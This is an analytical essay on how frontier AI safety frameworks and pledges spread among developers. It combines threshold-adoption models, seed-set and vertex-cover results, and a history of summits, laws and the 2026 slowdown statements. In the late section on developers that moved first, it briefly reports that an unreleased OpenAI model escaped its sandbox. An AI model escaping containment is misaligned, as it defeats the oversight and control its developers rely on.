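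The case in which every company watches every other is also hard to reconcile with what has already happened. Twelve companies have a frontier safety framework, and at most one of them, the last to adopt, could have waited for all the others, so the rule could explain the timing of only that one. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that each company watches just a few rivals, or that the companies are waiting for each other to do something more demanding than publish a framework. Both replies are reasonable, but they lead to different predictions.

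Loops also affect how long adoption takes. The ring needs one seed and four rounds, while the group in which everyone watches everyone needs three seeds and two rounds. Waiting can cause a long delay without stopping adoption only if firms wait in long one-way chains, and a supply chain with three tiers isn't long. Finding out whether real AI suppliers and buyers wait in one direction, in both or not at all would take data, not just this arithmetic.

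### An upper limit on the number of seeds

Someone who knows only how many others each firm waits for can still put a ceiling on the number of seeds. If firm $i$ waits for $d_i$ others, some set of at most

$$\sum_i \frac{d_i}{d_i+1}$$

seeds will bring in everyone. This is the unanimous case of a bound for any thresholds that Khoshkhah, Soltani and Zaker (2012), in *Dynamic monopolies in directed graphs*, credit to earlier work by Ackerman and colleagues.

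One way to prove it is to put the firms in a random order and make a firm a seed unless every firm it waits for comes before it. The other firms can then adopt in that order. A firm avoids being a seed only if it comes after all $d_i$ firms it waits for, which happens with probability $1/(d_i+1)$. The sum is therefore the average number of seeds over all orders, and at least one order has no more seeds than the average.

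For the twelve firms with mutual ties, each cloud contributes 4/5, each developer 5/6 and each buyer 2/3. The total is 8.9, so the bound allows eight seeds, twice as many as needed. The bound is even looser for the one-way supply chain, where it allows six seeds though none are needed beyond the willing clouds.

The bound is exact when firms form separate groups in which everyone waits for everyone else. All but one member of each group must then adopt first, so three groups of four firms need nine seeds, which matches the formula. This is therefore the worst arrangement under unanimity. The twelve-firm industry needs fewer seeds because most of its ties run through the same four companies.

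A majority rule lowers the maximum number of firms that might have to adopt first. Khoshkhah and his co-authors proved that a well-chosen half of the firms is always enough to lead the rest to adopt if all ties are one-way, every firm waits for at least one other, and each adopts once a strict majority of those it waits for have adopted.

Softening the rule does not always reduce the number of seeds, however. These are the smallest seed sets for the twelve firms with mutual ties:

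| How many of its partners must adopt before a firm does | Fewest seeds |
|---|---|
| All | 4 |
| More than half | 4 |
| All but one | 3 |
| At least half | 2 |
| Any one | 1 |

Moving from unanimity to a strict majority does not reduce the number of seeds needed here, because each buyer has only two developers and more than half of two is still two. It does change which firms can go first. Under a majority rule, the four seeds could be both clouds and any two buyers that have no developer in common. A practice that spread from those four to all twelve firms would rule out unanimity but not a majority rule. Knowing which firms moved first can therefore be more informative about the rule than knowing how many did.

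### Finding the smallest set

The problem of choosing the fewest seeds that will bring in a whole network is called target set selection. It grew out of research on viral marketing, where a company wants to give away as few free samples as possible. Feige and Kogan (2019), in *Target Set Selection for Conservative Populations*, call it "notoriously difficult to approximate". The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

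Unanimity with mutual ties is one of the easier versions of the problem. A simple method finds a set of seeds at most twice the smallest possible size. It picks a tie with no seed at either end, makes both firms seeds, and repeats until every tie has a seed. The chosen ties share no firms, so any vertex cover must include at least one separate firm for each of them, and the method uses two. On the twelve firms, it always picks all four developers and four of their partners. These eight seeds are twice the minimum of four, the worst result the method can give.

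For decades, no one knew whether any fast method could reliably do better. Dinur and Safra, in *On the hardness of approximating vertex cover*, proved that guaranteeing a factor below 1.3606 is NP-hard. Minzer (2021), in *18.218 Topics in Combinatorics Spring 2021*, taught the stronger result that two is essentially the limit, but this result assumes the unique games conjecture. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes the conjecture roughly as the claim that a certain problem of satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard even to approximate poorly.

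An unreleased OpenAI model proved the conjecture in 2026. It also proved, without relying on the conjecture, that guaranteeing any fixed factor below two for vertex cover is NP-hard. The same set of results, catalogued in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), includes a proof that for loops of one-way waiting, guaranteeing any constant factor, however large, is NP-hard. Feige and Kogan had shown that the same is true of some networks in which every firm needs two adopting partners, provided the conjecture held, so their result is now unconditional.

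Finding the smallest seed set is usually harder when firms don't need all their partners to adopt first, even though the set is often smaller. Under unanimity, the minimum can be approximated within a factor of two. Bazgan, Chopin and colleagues, in *Parameterized Approximability of Maximizing the Spread of Influence in Networks*, contrast this with majority thresholds and thresholds of at most two, for which earlier work had ruled out any constant-factor approximation under standard assumptions.

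Finding the smallest seed set is easy for a dozen AI developers, because twelve firms have only 4,096 possible seed sets and a computer can check them all almost instantly. Larger industries often shrink to a manageable core, because a firm that nobody waits for belongs to no loop and never has to be a seed. That could remove thousands of hospitals, banks and software companies from the problem. In a supply chain where every tie is between neighbouring tiers, the smallest vertex cover is easy to compute at any size, as Dvořák and colleagues' remarks on two-sided networks imply. This is no longer guaranteed if rivals within a tier also have ties. The practical difficulty is finding out which firms wait for which others, and algorithms don't help with that.

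### A limited number of seeds

A regulator or industry body may be able to persuade only a few firms, and will want to know how far adoption will spread from them. In the twelve-firm industry with mutual ties, the results of such a campaign are very uneven.

| Developers persuaded | Other firms that follow |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 8 |

The fourth developer to adopt brings in more firms than the first three combined. A campaign that stopped after one developer had adopted and nobody had followed would look like a failure, even though it was a quarter of the way to complete adoption. The lack of followers also wouldn't be evidence that buyers don't care what developers do.

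These increasing returns partly explain why the limited version is so difficult. Bazgan and colleagues proved that unanimity is no longer an easy case when the number of seeds is fixed. Under standard assumptions, no fast method can guarantee a result close to the largest possible number of followers in every network.

### Why hubs matter

A hub makes a good seed because it is part of many ties. If 100 mutual ties form a star, with one hub and 100 partners, the hub alone is a sufficient seed, and everyone else adopts in the next round. A ring of 100 firms also has 100 mutual ties, but its smallest seed set has 50 members.

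This advantage depends on the hub being a seed. If it isn't, all 100 of the other firms must be seeds for the whole star to adopt. When each firm has a 10% chance of being a seed, adoption in the star averages 19%, but few outcomes are close to that average. One time in ten the hub is a seed and every firm adopts. The rest of the time adoption usually stays at around 10%. Someone looking at a single industry like this would see either full adoption or very little, and might easily attribute the result to the firms' attitudes to safety when it really depended on one company's decision.

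The reverse side of a hub's usefulness is the damage it does as a holdout. Suppose one of the twelve firms refuses to adopt under any circumstances, and all the other firms follow the rule. The number that end up adopting depends on which firm refuses and which way the waiting runs:

| Firm that refuses | One-way waiting, willing clouds start | Mutual waiting, willing developers start |
|---|---|---|
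| A cloud | 1 | 11 |
| A developer | 8 | 6 |
| A buyer | 11 | 11 |

With one-way waiting, a cloud's refusal stops all four developers and, through them, all six buyers, so only the other cloud adopts. With mutual waiting, the same refusal stops no other company, because the developers go first anyway. In that case, a developer's refusal blocks both clouds and three buyers. The number of ties a company has therefore doesn't determine how much its refusal matters. Clouds have fewer ties than developers in this industry, but with one-way waiting their refusal can block far more companies.

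Persuading the biggest companies first is good advice when ties are mutual. In the one-way supply chain, the developers have the most ties, but none of them needs persuading if the cloud providers are willing. When the developers also wait for one another, three of them need persuading because of their rivalry, and each developer's three buyers make no difference.

Small seed sets may also save less than they appear to, because counting seeds treats every firm as equally easy to persuade. Feige and Kogan also consider partial incentives, where each unit of payment lowers a firm's threshold by one. Under unanimity with mutual ties, the lowest total payment equals the number of ties. On each tie, at least one firm must agree to stop waiting for the other, and paying for exactly one such concession per tie is enough. In the twelve-firm industry that costs 20 units, which could go toward releasing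 each developer from waiting for its five partners, or toward releasing the clouds from waiting for developers and the developers from waiting for buyers.

Hubs lose their advantage under this kind of pricing, because a developer with five partners costs five times as much to persuade as a firm with one. This may describe AI companies better if each partner that hasn't adopted adds its own cost, such as a separate integration that won't work or another competitor that can undercut the first mover. If most of the cost of adopting is instead a fixed sum, such as the salary of a security team, a hub costs little more to persuade than any other firm, and starting with the hubs saves a great deal.

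## How fast have safety standards spread among AI developers?

Half of the companies that have promised to publish a frontier safety framework did so within 17 months of the first one, which is fast compared with a similar pledge by carmakers. But the spread then nearly stopped. METR counted the same twelve frameworks in December 2025 as in March 2025, and at least two companies that had made the promise in 2024 still had not published a framework in June 2026. Adoption has come in bursts, mostly around international summits.

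### Twelve frameworks in 18 months

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. A few days later, sixteen companies signed a joint pledge at a summit in Seoul, each promising to publish a framework (UK government, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). According to a UK government press release, they also committed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not reduce its risks sufficiently.

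Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that eight of the sixteen developers had already agreed, at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, to "deepen" access to their future models before release. The Seoul pledge added a deadline, which *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, gives as the Paris AI summit of February 2025.

Naver, the South Korean internet company, and Magic, an American start-up that builds coding models, published frameworks in the summer of 2024. Magic had not signed anything at that point. It joined the list of signatories on 7 February 2025, along with Nvidia and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, bringing the total to twenty (MLex, 2025).

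After Magic published its framework, no other company published one for about half a year. Then seven companies published theirs in early 2025, most within days of the deadline. METR listed twelve frameworks in both the March and December 2025 editions of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

| Date | Event | Frameworks so far |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes | 1 |
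| November 2023 | Bletchley Park summit | 1 |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes | 2 |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes; sixteen companies sign at Seoul | 3 |
| Summer 2024 | Naver and Magic publish | 5 |
| February–March 2025 | Four more companies sign; Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI publish; Paris summit | 12 |
| July–August 2025 | EU code of practice appears; the duties behind it begin to apply | 12 |
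| January 2026 | California's SB 53 takes effect | at least 12 |
| September 2026 | Six companies sign a White House accord | at least 12 |
| November 2026 | Ten companies sign the Paris Call | at least 12 |

Nine days after the deadline, the Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, concluded that most of the original sixteen had not fully kept the promise. Its examples included Mistral, which had not published a document by then, but also Meta and xAI, which had.

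### The companies that have not published

Eight of the twenty signatories are missing from METR's count. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists no framework for six of them: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu (now Z.ai). The other two are partial cases. IBM has summarised its existing governance practices without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung has published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

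The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade nine leading developers for the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, updates part of this list to 3 June 2026. Mistral and Z.ai still had no published framework. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, which had not signed at Seoul, had none either.

Location seems to matter a lot. Nine of the twelve companies with frameworks are American, and none is Chinese, although three Chinese companies signed. If every developer were waiting for every other, we would expect the holdouts to be spread more evenly across countries. But Chinese developers also work under different laws, and they may watch one another more than they watch OpenAI.

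The eight signatories that have not published a framework are in different situations. Inflection's founders left for Microsoft two months before the Seoul summit, and the company has stopped building frontier models, so it has little to write a framework about. Mistral is still building large models and has signed several safety pledges, but it has not published a framework.

### Europe's code of practice

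The European Union's AI Act places legally binding duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and companies that provide the most capable models have extra duties related to severe risks. Companies can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice, which was published in July 2025.

Four of the nine companies in the index signed the whole code: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have taken no public position.

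The code makes adopters harder to count. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, signatories must supply a framework to the EU's AI Office, while California requires large developers to publish theirs online. Mistral could therefore have given regulators a framework that nobody else has seen. An outside observer would count it as a holdout, and its rivals might too. Under the unanimity rule, waiting firms respond to the adoption they can see, so a confidential framework might not lead them to adopt.

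### California and New York

California's SB 53 has required "large frontier developers" to publish a framework since 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California's SB 53*, 2026). A large frontier developer is a company that has trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and that, with its affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year (WSGR Data Advisor, *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers*, 2025). Smaller companies above the computing limit have lighter duties, including transparency reports.

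These tests leave out many of the companies that have not published. When the law passed, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that outside analysts estimated only a few models exceeded the computing limit, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. It expected other major laboratories to exceed the limit soon, but DeepSeek's latest models fell below it.

California's legislators knew that SB 53 mostly codified what leading developers already did. They found, in a passage of the law reproduced in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), that "the major artificial intelligence developers have already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as best practice, but that not all developers reported consistently enough. SB 53 has therefore done more to change existing adopters' obligations than to add new adopters. All five companies with frameworks in the index published their first one without the law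 requiring it.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also requires large developers to publish their safety protocols, but it does not take effect until 2027. It therefore can't explain anything in the record so far, except perhaps if companies have been preparing for it. According to the Future of Life Institute, developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York. Both states require a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

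### Two pledges in the autumn of 2026

On 29 September 2026, the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump at the White House. Its formal name is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies agreed to adopt "robust internal controls", have an independent auditor check them, and set up a board committee to read the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

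Six weeks later, on 9 November, ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at a meeting hosted by President Macron. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia, along with six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The declaration stayed open to further endorsements, and the list in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits Sakana AI.

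Developers who signed the Paris Call committed to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promised to have mechanisms for shutting a model down, including during training and internal use, and to support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". There are no common limits on risk. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not join, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussion.

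Only four of the twelve companies with published frameworks signed in Paris: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other six signatories were not on METR's list of such companies. Some, such as the video avatar company Synthesia, are not obvious candidates for a policy on catastrophic risk.

Google and Meta had signed in Washington weeks earlier, so their absence from Paris does not show that they refuse safety pledges in general. The table compares the four commitments across the nine companies in the index.

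| Company | First published framework | EU code | White House accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Signed | Signed (as Google) | Not listed |
| Meta | February 2025 | Declined | Signed | Not listed |
| xAI | February 2025 | One chapter | Signed | Not listed |
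| Mistral | None by June 2026 | Signed | Not listed | Signed |
| Z.ai | None by June 2026 | No public stance | Not listed | Not listed |
| Alibaba Cloud | None by June 2026 | No public stance | Not listed | Not listed |
| DeepSeek | None by June 2026 | No public stance | Not listed | Not listed |

Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies with a yes in every column. The others can't be ranked simply from most to least willing. Meta published a framework and then declined to sign the code, whereas Mistral signed the code and the Paris Call without publishing a framework. A test of the unanimity rule therefore has to treat each requirement separately, because a firm that blocks others on one requirement may have adopted another early.

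### Is that slow?

The answer depends on which companies we count and what we count as adoption. Half of the twenty Seoul signatories had published frameworks by February 2025, 17 months after Anthropic published the first one and about nine months after the pledge. The nine companies in the index passed the halfway mark the same month, when the fifth published. Reaching three quarters would take fifteen signatories or seven of the nine companies, but METR counted only twelve signatories in December 2025, and still only five of the nine had published by June 2026, 33 months after the first framework.

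Even the first half of adoption looks slow under a stricter definition. METR found in its December 2025 edition that nine of the twelve frameworks set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards. Eight gave conditions for halting development. Adoption among the twenty signatories was therefore 45% if a framework must include thresholds to count, and 40% if it must say when development would stop. Putting a framework into practice takes even longer. By June 2026, the Future of Life Institute rated only Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks as substantially implemented, while those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were in progress.

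Carmakers are a useful comparison, partly because there were also twenty of them. In March 2016, the companies selling almost all new cars in the United States promised the federal road safety regulator and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research group, that they would make automatic emergency braking standard on nearly every new car by September 2022. Tesla and Mercedes-Benz had done so by August 2017, ten of the twenty by August 2020, and all twenty by the end of 2023.

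The carmakers took about three years to get from the first adopter to half, roughly twice as long as the AI developers, and about six years to get from the first to the last. Their job was harder, because fitting brakes and sensors to millions of cars means redesigning them, while a small team can write a framework in a few months. The AI developers' quick start is therefore less impressive than it looks from the raw numbers. Every carmaker did eventually adopt, whereas some AI developers still have not, even though their task is much easier.

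Even 17 months is a long time in AI development. While half of the signatories were publishing their frameworks, Anthropic went from Claude 2 to Claude 3, 3.5 and 3.7. Mistral released two new versions of its largest model between signing at Seoul and June 2026, and Z.ai moved from GLM-4 to GLM-5. By then, Anthropic's Mythos system had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities in nearly every major operating system and browser. Because AI changes this quickly, a delay of two years means that several generations of models came out before their developers had published how they would handle severe risks.

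"Slow" therefore describes the long wait for the remaining companies and the lag between safety policies and new models, but not the spread of the first twelve frameworks. An explanation based on waiting has to account for both the rapid start and the near standstill that followed. The unanimity rule can easily produce a standstill, but nobody has yet identified a holdout that Mistral or Z.ai might be waiting for.

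### Bunching at summits and deadlines

The publication dates cluster far more than they would by chance. If companies had published the twelve frameworks at random times over the 28 months from September 2023 to December 2025, a typical three-month period would have included one or two. Seven came out in the first three months of 2025. Those seven and Google DeepMind's, which came out just before the Seoul summit, bring the number published close to a summit to eight of the twelve.

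The order in which the first five frameworks appeared is consistent with almost any account of firms watching each other. OpenAI published three months after Anthropic, and Google DeepMind five months after OpenAI, which is enough time to read a rival's policy and write one's own. But several of the February 2025 frameworks appeared only days apart, too close together for one company to have read another's before starting to write. A company could still have held back a finished draft until a rival published, and only internal records would show whether any did.

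The pattern of adoption also fits poorly with the pure unanimity rule, under which no wave of adopters should be larger than the last. Two firms adopted standards in the last four months of 2023, three in 2024 and seven in early 2025, then none for the rest of that year. Calendar years don't correspond to the model's rounds, and a prediction for large networks may not hold for twenty firms. Still, adoption that speeds up before it stops is closer to what the softer threshold rules predict, or to what a deadline would produce.

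Signatures cluster in time even more than frameworks do, because companies usually sign together. Sixteen companies signed on one day in May 2024, four on one day in February 2025, six on one day in September 2026 and ten on one day that November. When companies sign jointly, none has to go first, which may be why governments arrange joint signings. But testing the rule requires an order of adoption, and joint signings leave none to study.

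Revisions to safety frameworks also cluster in time. The Future of Life Institute observed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. METR's catalogue lists four versions of Anthropic's policy in the 20 months from September 2023 to May 2025. Another four followed between February and May 2026, soon after SB 53 took effect. Anthropic was also preparing some of its most capable models in those months, which would have given it reasons to revise its policy even without the law.

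## Do AI developers wait for all their rivals?

AI developers don't wait for all their rivals before adopting most safety requirements. Leading developers have published frameworks, test results and new safeguards while some of their rivals had none. Their written policies mention waiting for everyone mainly for the most expensive step, holding back a very capable model until its developer can show that it is safe. Even there, OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed training in 2026 before all their competitors had done so.

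### Anthropic's written conditions

Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains the most explicit conditions. This version took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. The table combines the appendix with the steps that Anthropic plans to take whatever its competitors do.

| Situation | Competitors that must act first | What Anthropic promises |
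|---|---|---|
| Existing protections against chemical and biological misuse; regular risk reports | None | To keep them up regardless |
| Anthropic is clearly ahead with a "highly capable" model | None | To delay until it can strongly argue that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead |
| Competitors are close, and all of them can make that argument | All | To match or exceed their safety, and to delay until it does |
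| Competitors are close, and at least one cannot make that argument | No number is enough while one holds out | No promise to delay |
| One competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | One | A "significant effort" to match it, not necessarily a delay |

So a single company may act before any rival does, after one does, or only after all do, depending on how burdensome the action is. Anthropic will try to copy a safeguard with a manageable burden after seeing one good example. It would accept a delay that could lose it its position only if it had a clear lead or every close competitor was behaving safely.

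Anthropic's promise to delay when it is ahead and its promise to delay when all competitors are safe amount to the same rule. Both concern only competitors that have built a highly capable model or soon will. If there are none, Anthropic has nobody to wait for, and the promise applies at once. If a careless rival catches up during a delay, Anthropic's promise to keep delaying lapses.

A model counts as "highly capable" only if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress is running at double the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect, with automated research as a plausible cause. Below that bar, the appendix contains only the promise to try to match a better safeguard. It is therefore weak evidence that AI companies wait for one another on safety in general.

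The appendix also differs logically from the unanimity rule. Under the rule, a firm adopts if and only if all the others have. Anthropic promises only the "if" part. It writes that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, and in April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. Rivals can therefore work out from the appendix when Anthropic has to delay, but they can't predict whether it will delay in other cases.

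Confirming that every rival meets a safety condition may be as hard as getting them all to meet it. Anthropic wants strong evidence about every close competitor, and concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which case applies. Suppose it were 90% sure that each competitor was safe, and that its doubts about them were independent. With three competitors, it would be 73% sure that all of them were safe, and with ten, only 35% sure, so every rival could meet the condition without Anthropic knowing it.

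If OpenAI and Google DeepMind copied the clause and all three companies were level, none would have promised to go first. The clause would commit a company to act only after the other two had made their models safe for their own reasons.

### Why Anthropic gave up its unilateral promise

Anthropic's main promise used to apply whatever its competitors did. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks below acceptable levels. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, replaced this with a list of steps Anthropic would take by itself and a more demanding list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to following the industry list unilaterally.

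One of several reasons Anthropic (2026) gave when it announced the change was that tests were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue confidently that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory trials took so much time that more powerful models were available by the end.

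Another reason was that governments had moved slowly and had come to care more about competitiveness. Finally, one company might be unable to put the strongest safeguards in place alone. Anthropic's example was the research organisation RAND's highest security level, which is meant to stop the most capable state hackers. RAND describes it as "currently not possible" and expects companies to need help from the national security community.

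Most of this has little to do with waiting for rivals. The tests would be just as ambiguous if every other developer had adopted the same policy. Google and OpenAI cannot provide the help needed from intelligence agencies, and a company that cannot reach a security level alone has a feasibility problem and is not holding out in the sense of the unanimity rule.

The policy itself puts more weight on competitors. It argues that the least careful developers would set the pace, and adds that a developer which paused alone would lose its ability to do safety research. But Anthropic also wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen". It changed its policy because of what it expected competitors to do, not because a particular competitor had done it. The unanimity rule leaves out expectations, since firms in the model respond only to what others have already done. A realistic version would need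 to include them, because a developer that expects a holdout may give up before there is one.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI researchers welcomed the new risk reports but feared that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, they still preferred that a company be honest about its constraints rather than make promises it wouldn't keep. They thought that whether the change did more good than harm would depend on how Anthropic carried it out and how its competitors reacted.

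Another defence was that the old promise had never been as firm as it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. This is a fair reply to the charge that Anthropic suddenly made safety depend on its rivals. It also weakens the earlier versions as evidence against the unanimity hypothesis, because a company can easily make a promise that looks unconditional if it has reserved the right to revise it.

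### Conditions at other companies

OpenAI took the opposite approach in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, committing to safeguards first and reserving the right to relax them if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. One such rival is enough, but the framework requires OpenAI to confirm rigorously that this has happened, announce publicly that it is adjusting its requirements, and judge that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

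This resembles unanimity in one respect, because OpenAI guarantees its full safeguards only while every developer of such systems has comparable ones. But one holdout has much milder consequences. If a single rival is careless, OpenAI is allowed to weaken its safeguards but doesn't have to, and they must still be stronger than the rival's.

Google DeepMind came closer to stating a unanimity rule. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommended some safeguards for the industry as a whole, because they would protect society only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection. It added that Google's own adoption might depend on whether others adopted them. The argument is more about effectiveness than cost. If several companies have equally dangerous models, a thief can steal from the one with the weakest security, so Google's extra security achieves little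 until all the others match it. The companies' safeguards are like the wheel and motor in the physicists' car, since each is of little use without the others.

That is probably the best reason for a developer to insist on unanimity. It applies to weight security, and to keeping dangerous instructions away from people who could ask another company's model. It doesn't apply to testing whether a developer's own model tries to deceive its users, because that test is useful even if no other company does the same. The wording "might depend" also leaves Google DeepMind free to act before its rivals do.

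Meta and Microsoft measured risk in ways that took competitors' models into account. In its February 2025 framework, Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a danger that existing models already posed would not count in the same way. In its framework from the same month, Microsoft considered how much a model adds to tools already available, including models anyone can download. With either approach, one competitor's dangerous release could lower what the company requires of itself, however careful its other competitors are, because the comparison is with the most dangerous tool available.

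### "We would slow down if everyone did"

In September 2026, executives began saying publicly that the industry should slow down together. Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees the company was open to slowing down "alongside other leading labs". Siddiqui (2026) noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that getting competitors to agree might be difficult.

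The next day, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for a slower pace, and the heads of three competitors endorsed the idea within nine hours. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI was formerly xAI, endorsed it about an hour after Amodei's call, followed by Altman and, in the evening, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Musk had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. Hassabis added that the details still needed work.

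Amodei (2026) divided the plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* into steps by who would have to take part. Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company, with access similar to an employee's, whether or not other developers did the same. Common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress would need coordination among companies in democratic countries, some of which would be legally difficult without government support. The last step would bring in authoritarian governments, chiefly China's. Amodei thought companies in democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese developers, who would otherwise pull ahead.

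The number of competitors a developer waits for may depend on how long it intends to delay. Suppose a company is three months ahead of its nearest American rival and nine months ahead of its nearest Chinese one. It can delay by six weeks on its own and still be in front. To stay in front after a six-month delay, it would need the other American companies to slow down as well, and after a year's delay it would also need the Chinese developers to do so.

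The actual gaps are close to those in the example. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei said that American companies are usually a few months apart at most, and that they usually lead Chinese models by no more than a year. A company that is already behind has no lead to lose, so waiting should hold back the followers more than the leaders, at least for requirements that slow development.

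Statements like these are weak evidence of what anyone would do. An executive who would never slow down could safely promise to do so if everyone else does, because the promise requires nothing until then. Someone who would slow down once two or three of the largest competitors did could also make the same promise. David Sacks, a former Trump official, proposed a better test that same weekend when he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government.

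### Developers that moved first

OpenAI had already slowed down. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that the company had paused its frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Some later accounts date the delay to September. OpenAI was responding to an incident at the company itself, much as the people in Weber's example open their umbrellas in response to rain.

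Anthropic's delay is harder to attribute to an incident. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November that the company had taken voluntary and unilateral steps towards the rules it wanted Congress to pass. It postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January at the earliest. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Amodei called the decision proactive, and that Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged the competitive disadvantage of slowing down.

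Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to safety and security. It paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers, the filters that catch misuse, and limited the internal use of one model. It did not pause smaller research projects, which Amodei expected to make up part of the lost time. Rojas also notes that OpenAI and Google had kept updating their models frequently.

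As written, Appendix A probably didn't require Anthropic to do any of this. If American companies are only a few months apart, it would be hard to show that no competitor would soon catch up. There was also no sign that every close competitor had made a strong case for its own safety. Anthropic therefore seems to have delayed in a situation where it had declined to promise a delay. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that OpenAI had gone first, but then the threshold would be one competitor rather than all of them.

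Still, Anthropic did less alone than it wants all developers to do together. It adopted a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new frontier model for research on improving later models, but Amodei recommends a wait of more than 60 days in legislation that would also bind its competitors. Waiting for rivals seems to have reduced how much Anthropic did without stopping it from acting, which a model that treats adoption as yes-or-no would miss. Some of the difference may instead be caution, since Anthropic had not tried such a waiting period before.

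Going first may also have done less harm than the arguments about competition suggest. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut. We can't separate the effect of the delay from that of other news in one day's trading, and investors may care more about growth over years than about a six-week delay. But we would not expect such a rise if investors thought Anthropic had given up its competitive position.

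Developers have also adopted less demanding safety practices without waiting for all their rivals. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks, and published one only in late August. In the meantime, OpenAI published a system card for GPT-5 and Anthropic published one for Claude Opus 4.1. In May 2025, Anthropic had also activated stronger protections against chemical and biological misuse, which it later judged it had done unilaterally and at reasonable cost. It says that some other companies have since introduced similar classifiers.

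The offer to let in outside evaluators spread even faster. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reports that on the day of Amodei's first essay, Altman said OpenAI would give evaluators access too. If OpenAI was waiting for competitors to go first, it needed only one to do so. It may also have been planning the step already, or have wanted to avoid looking less responsible than Anthropic in a week when AI safety was in the headlines.

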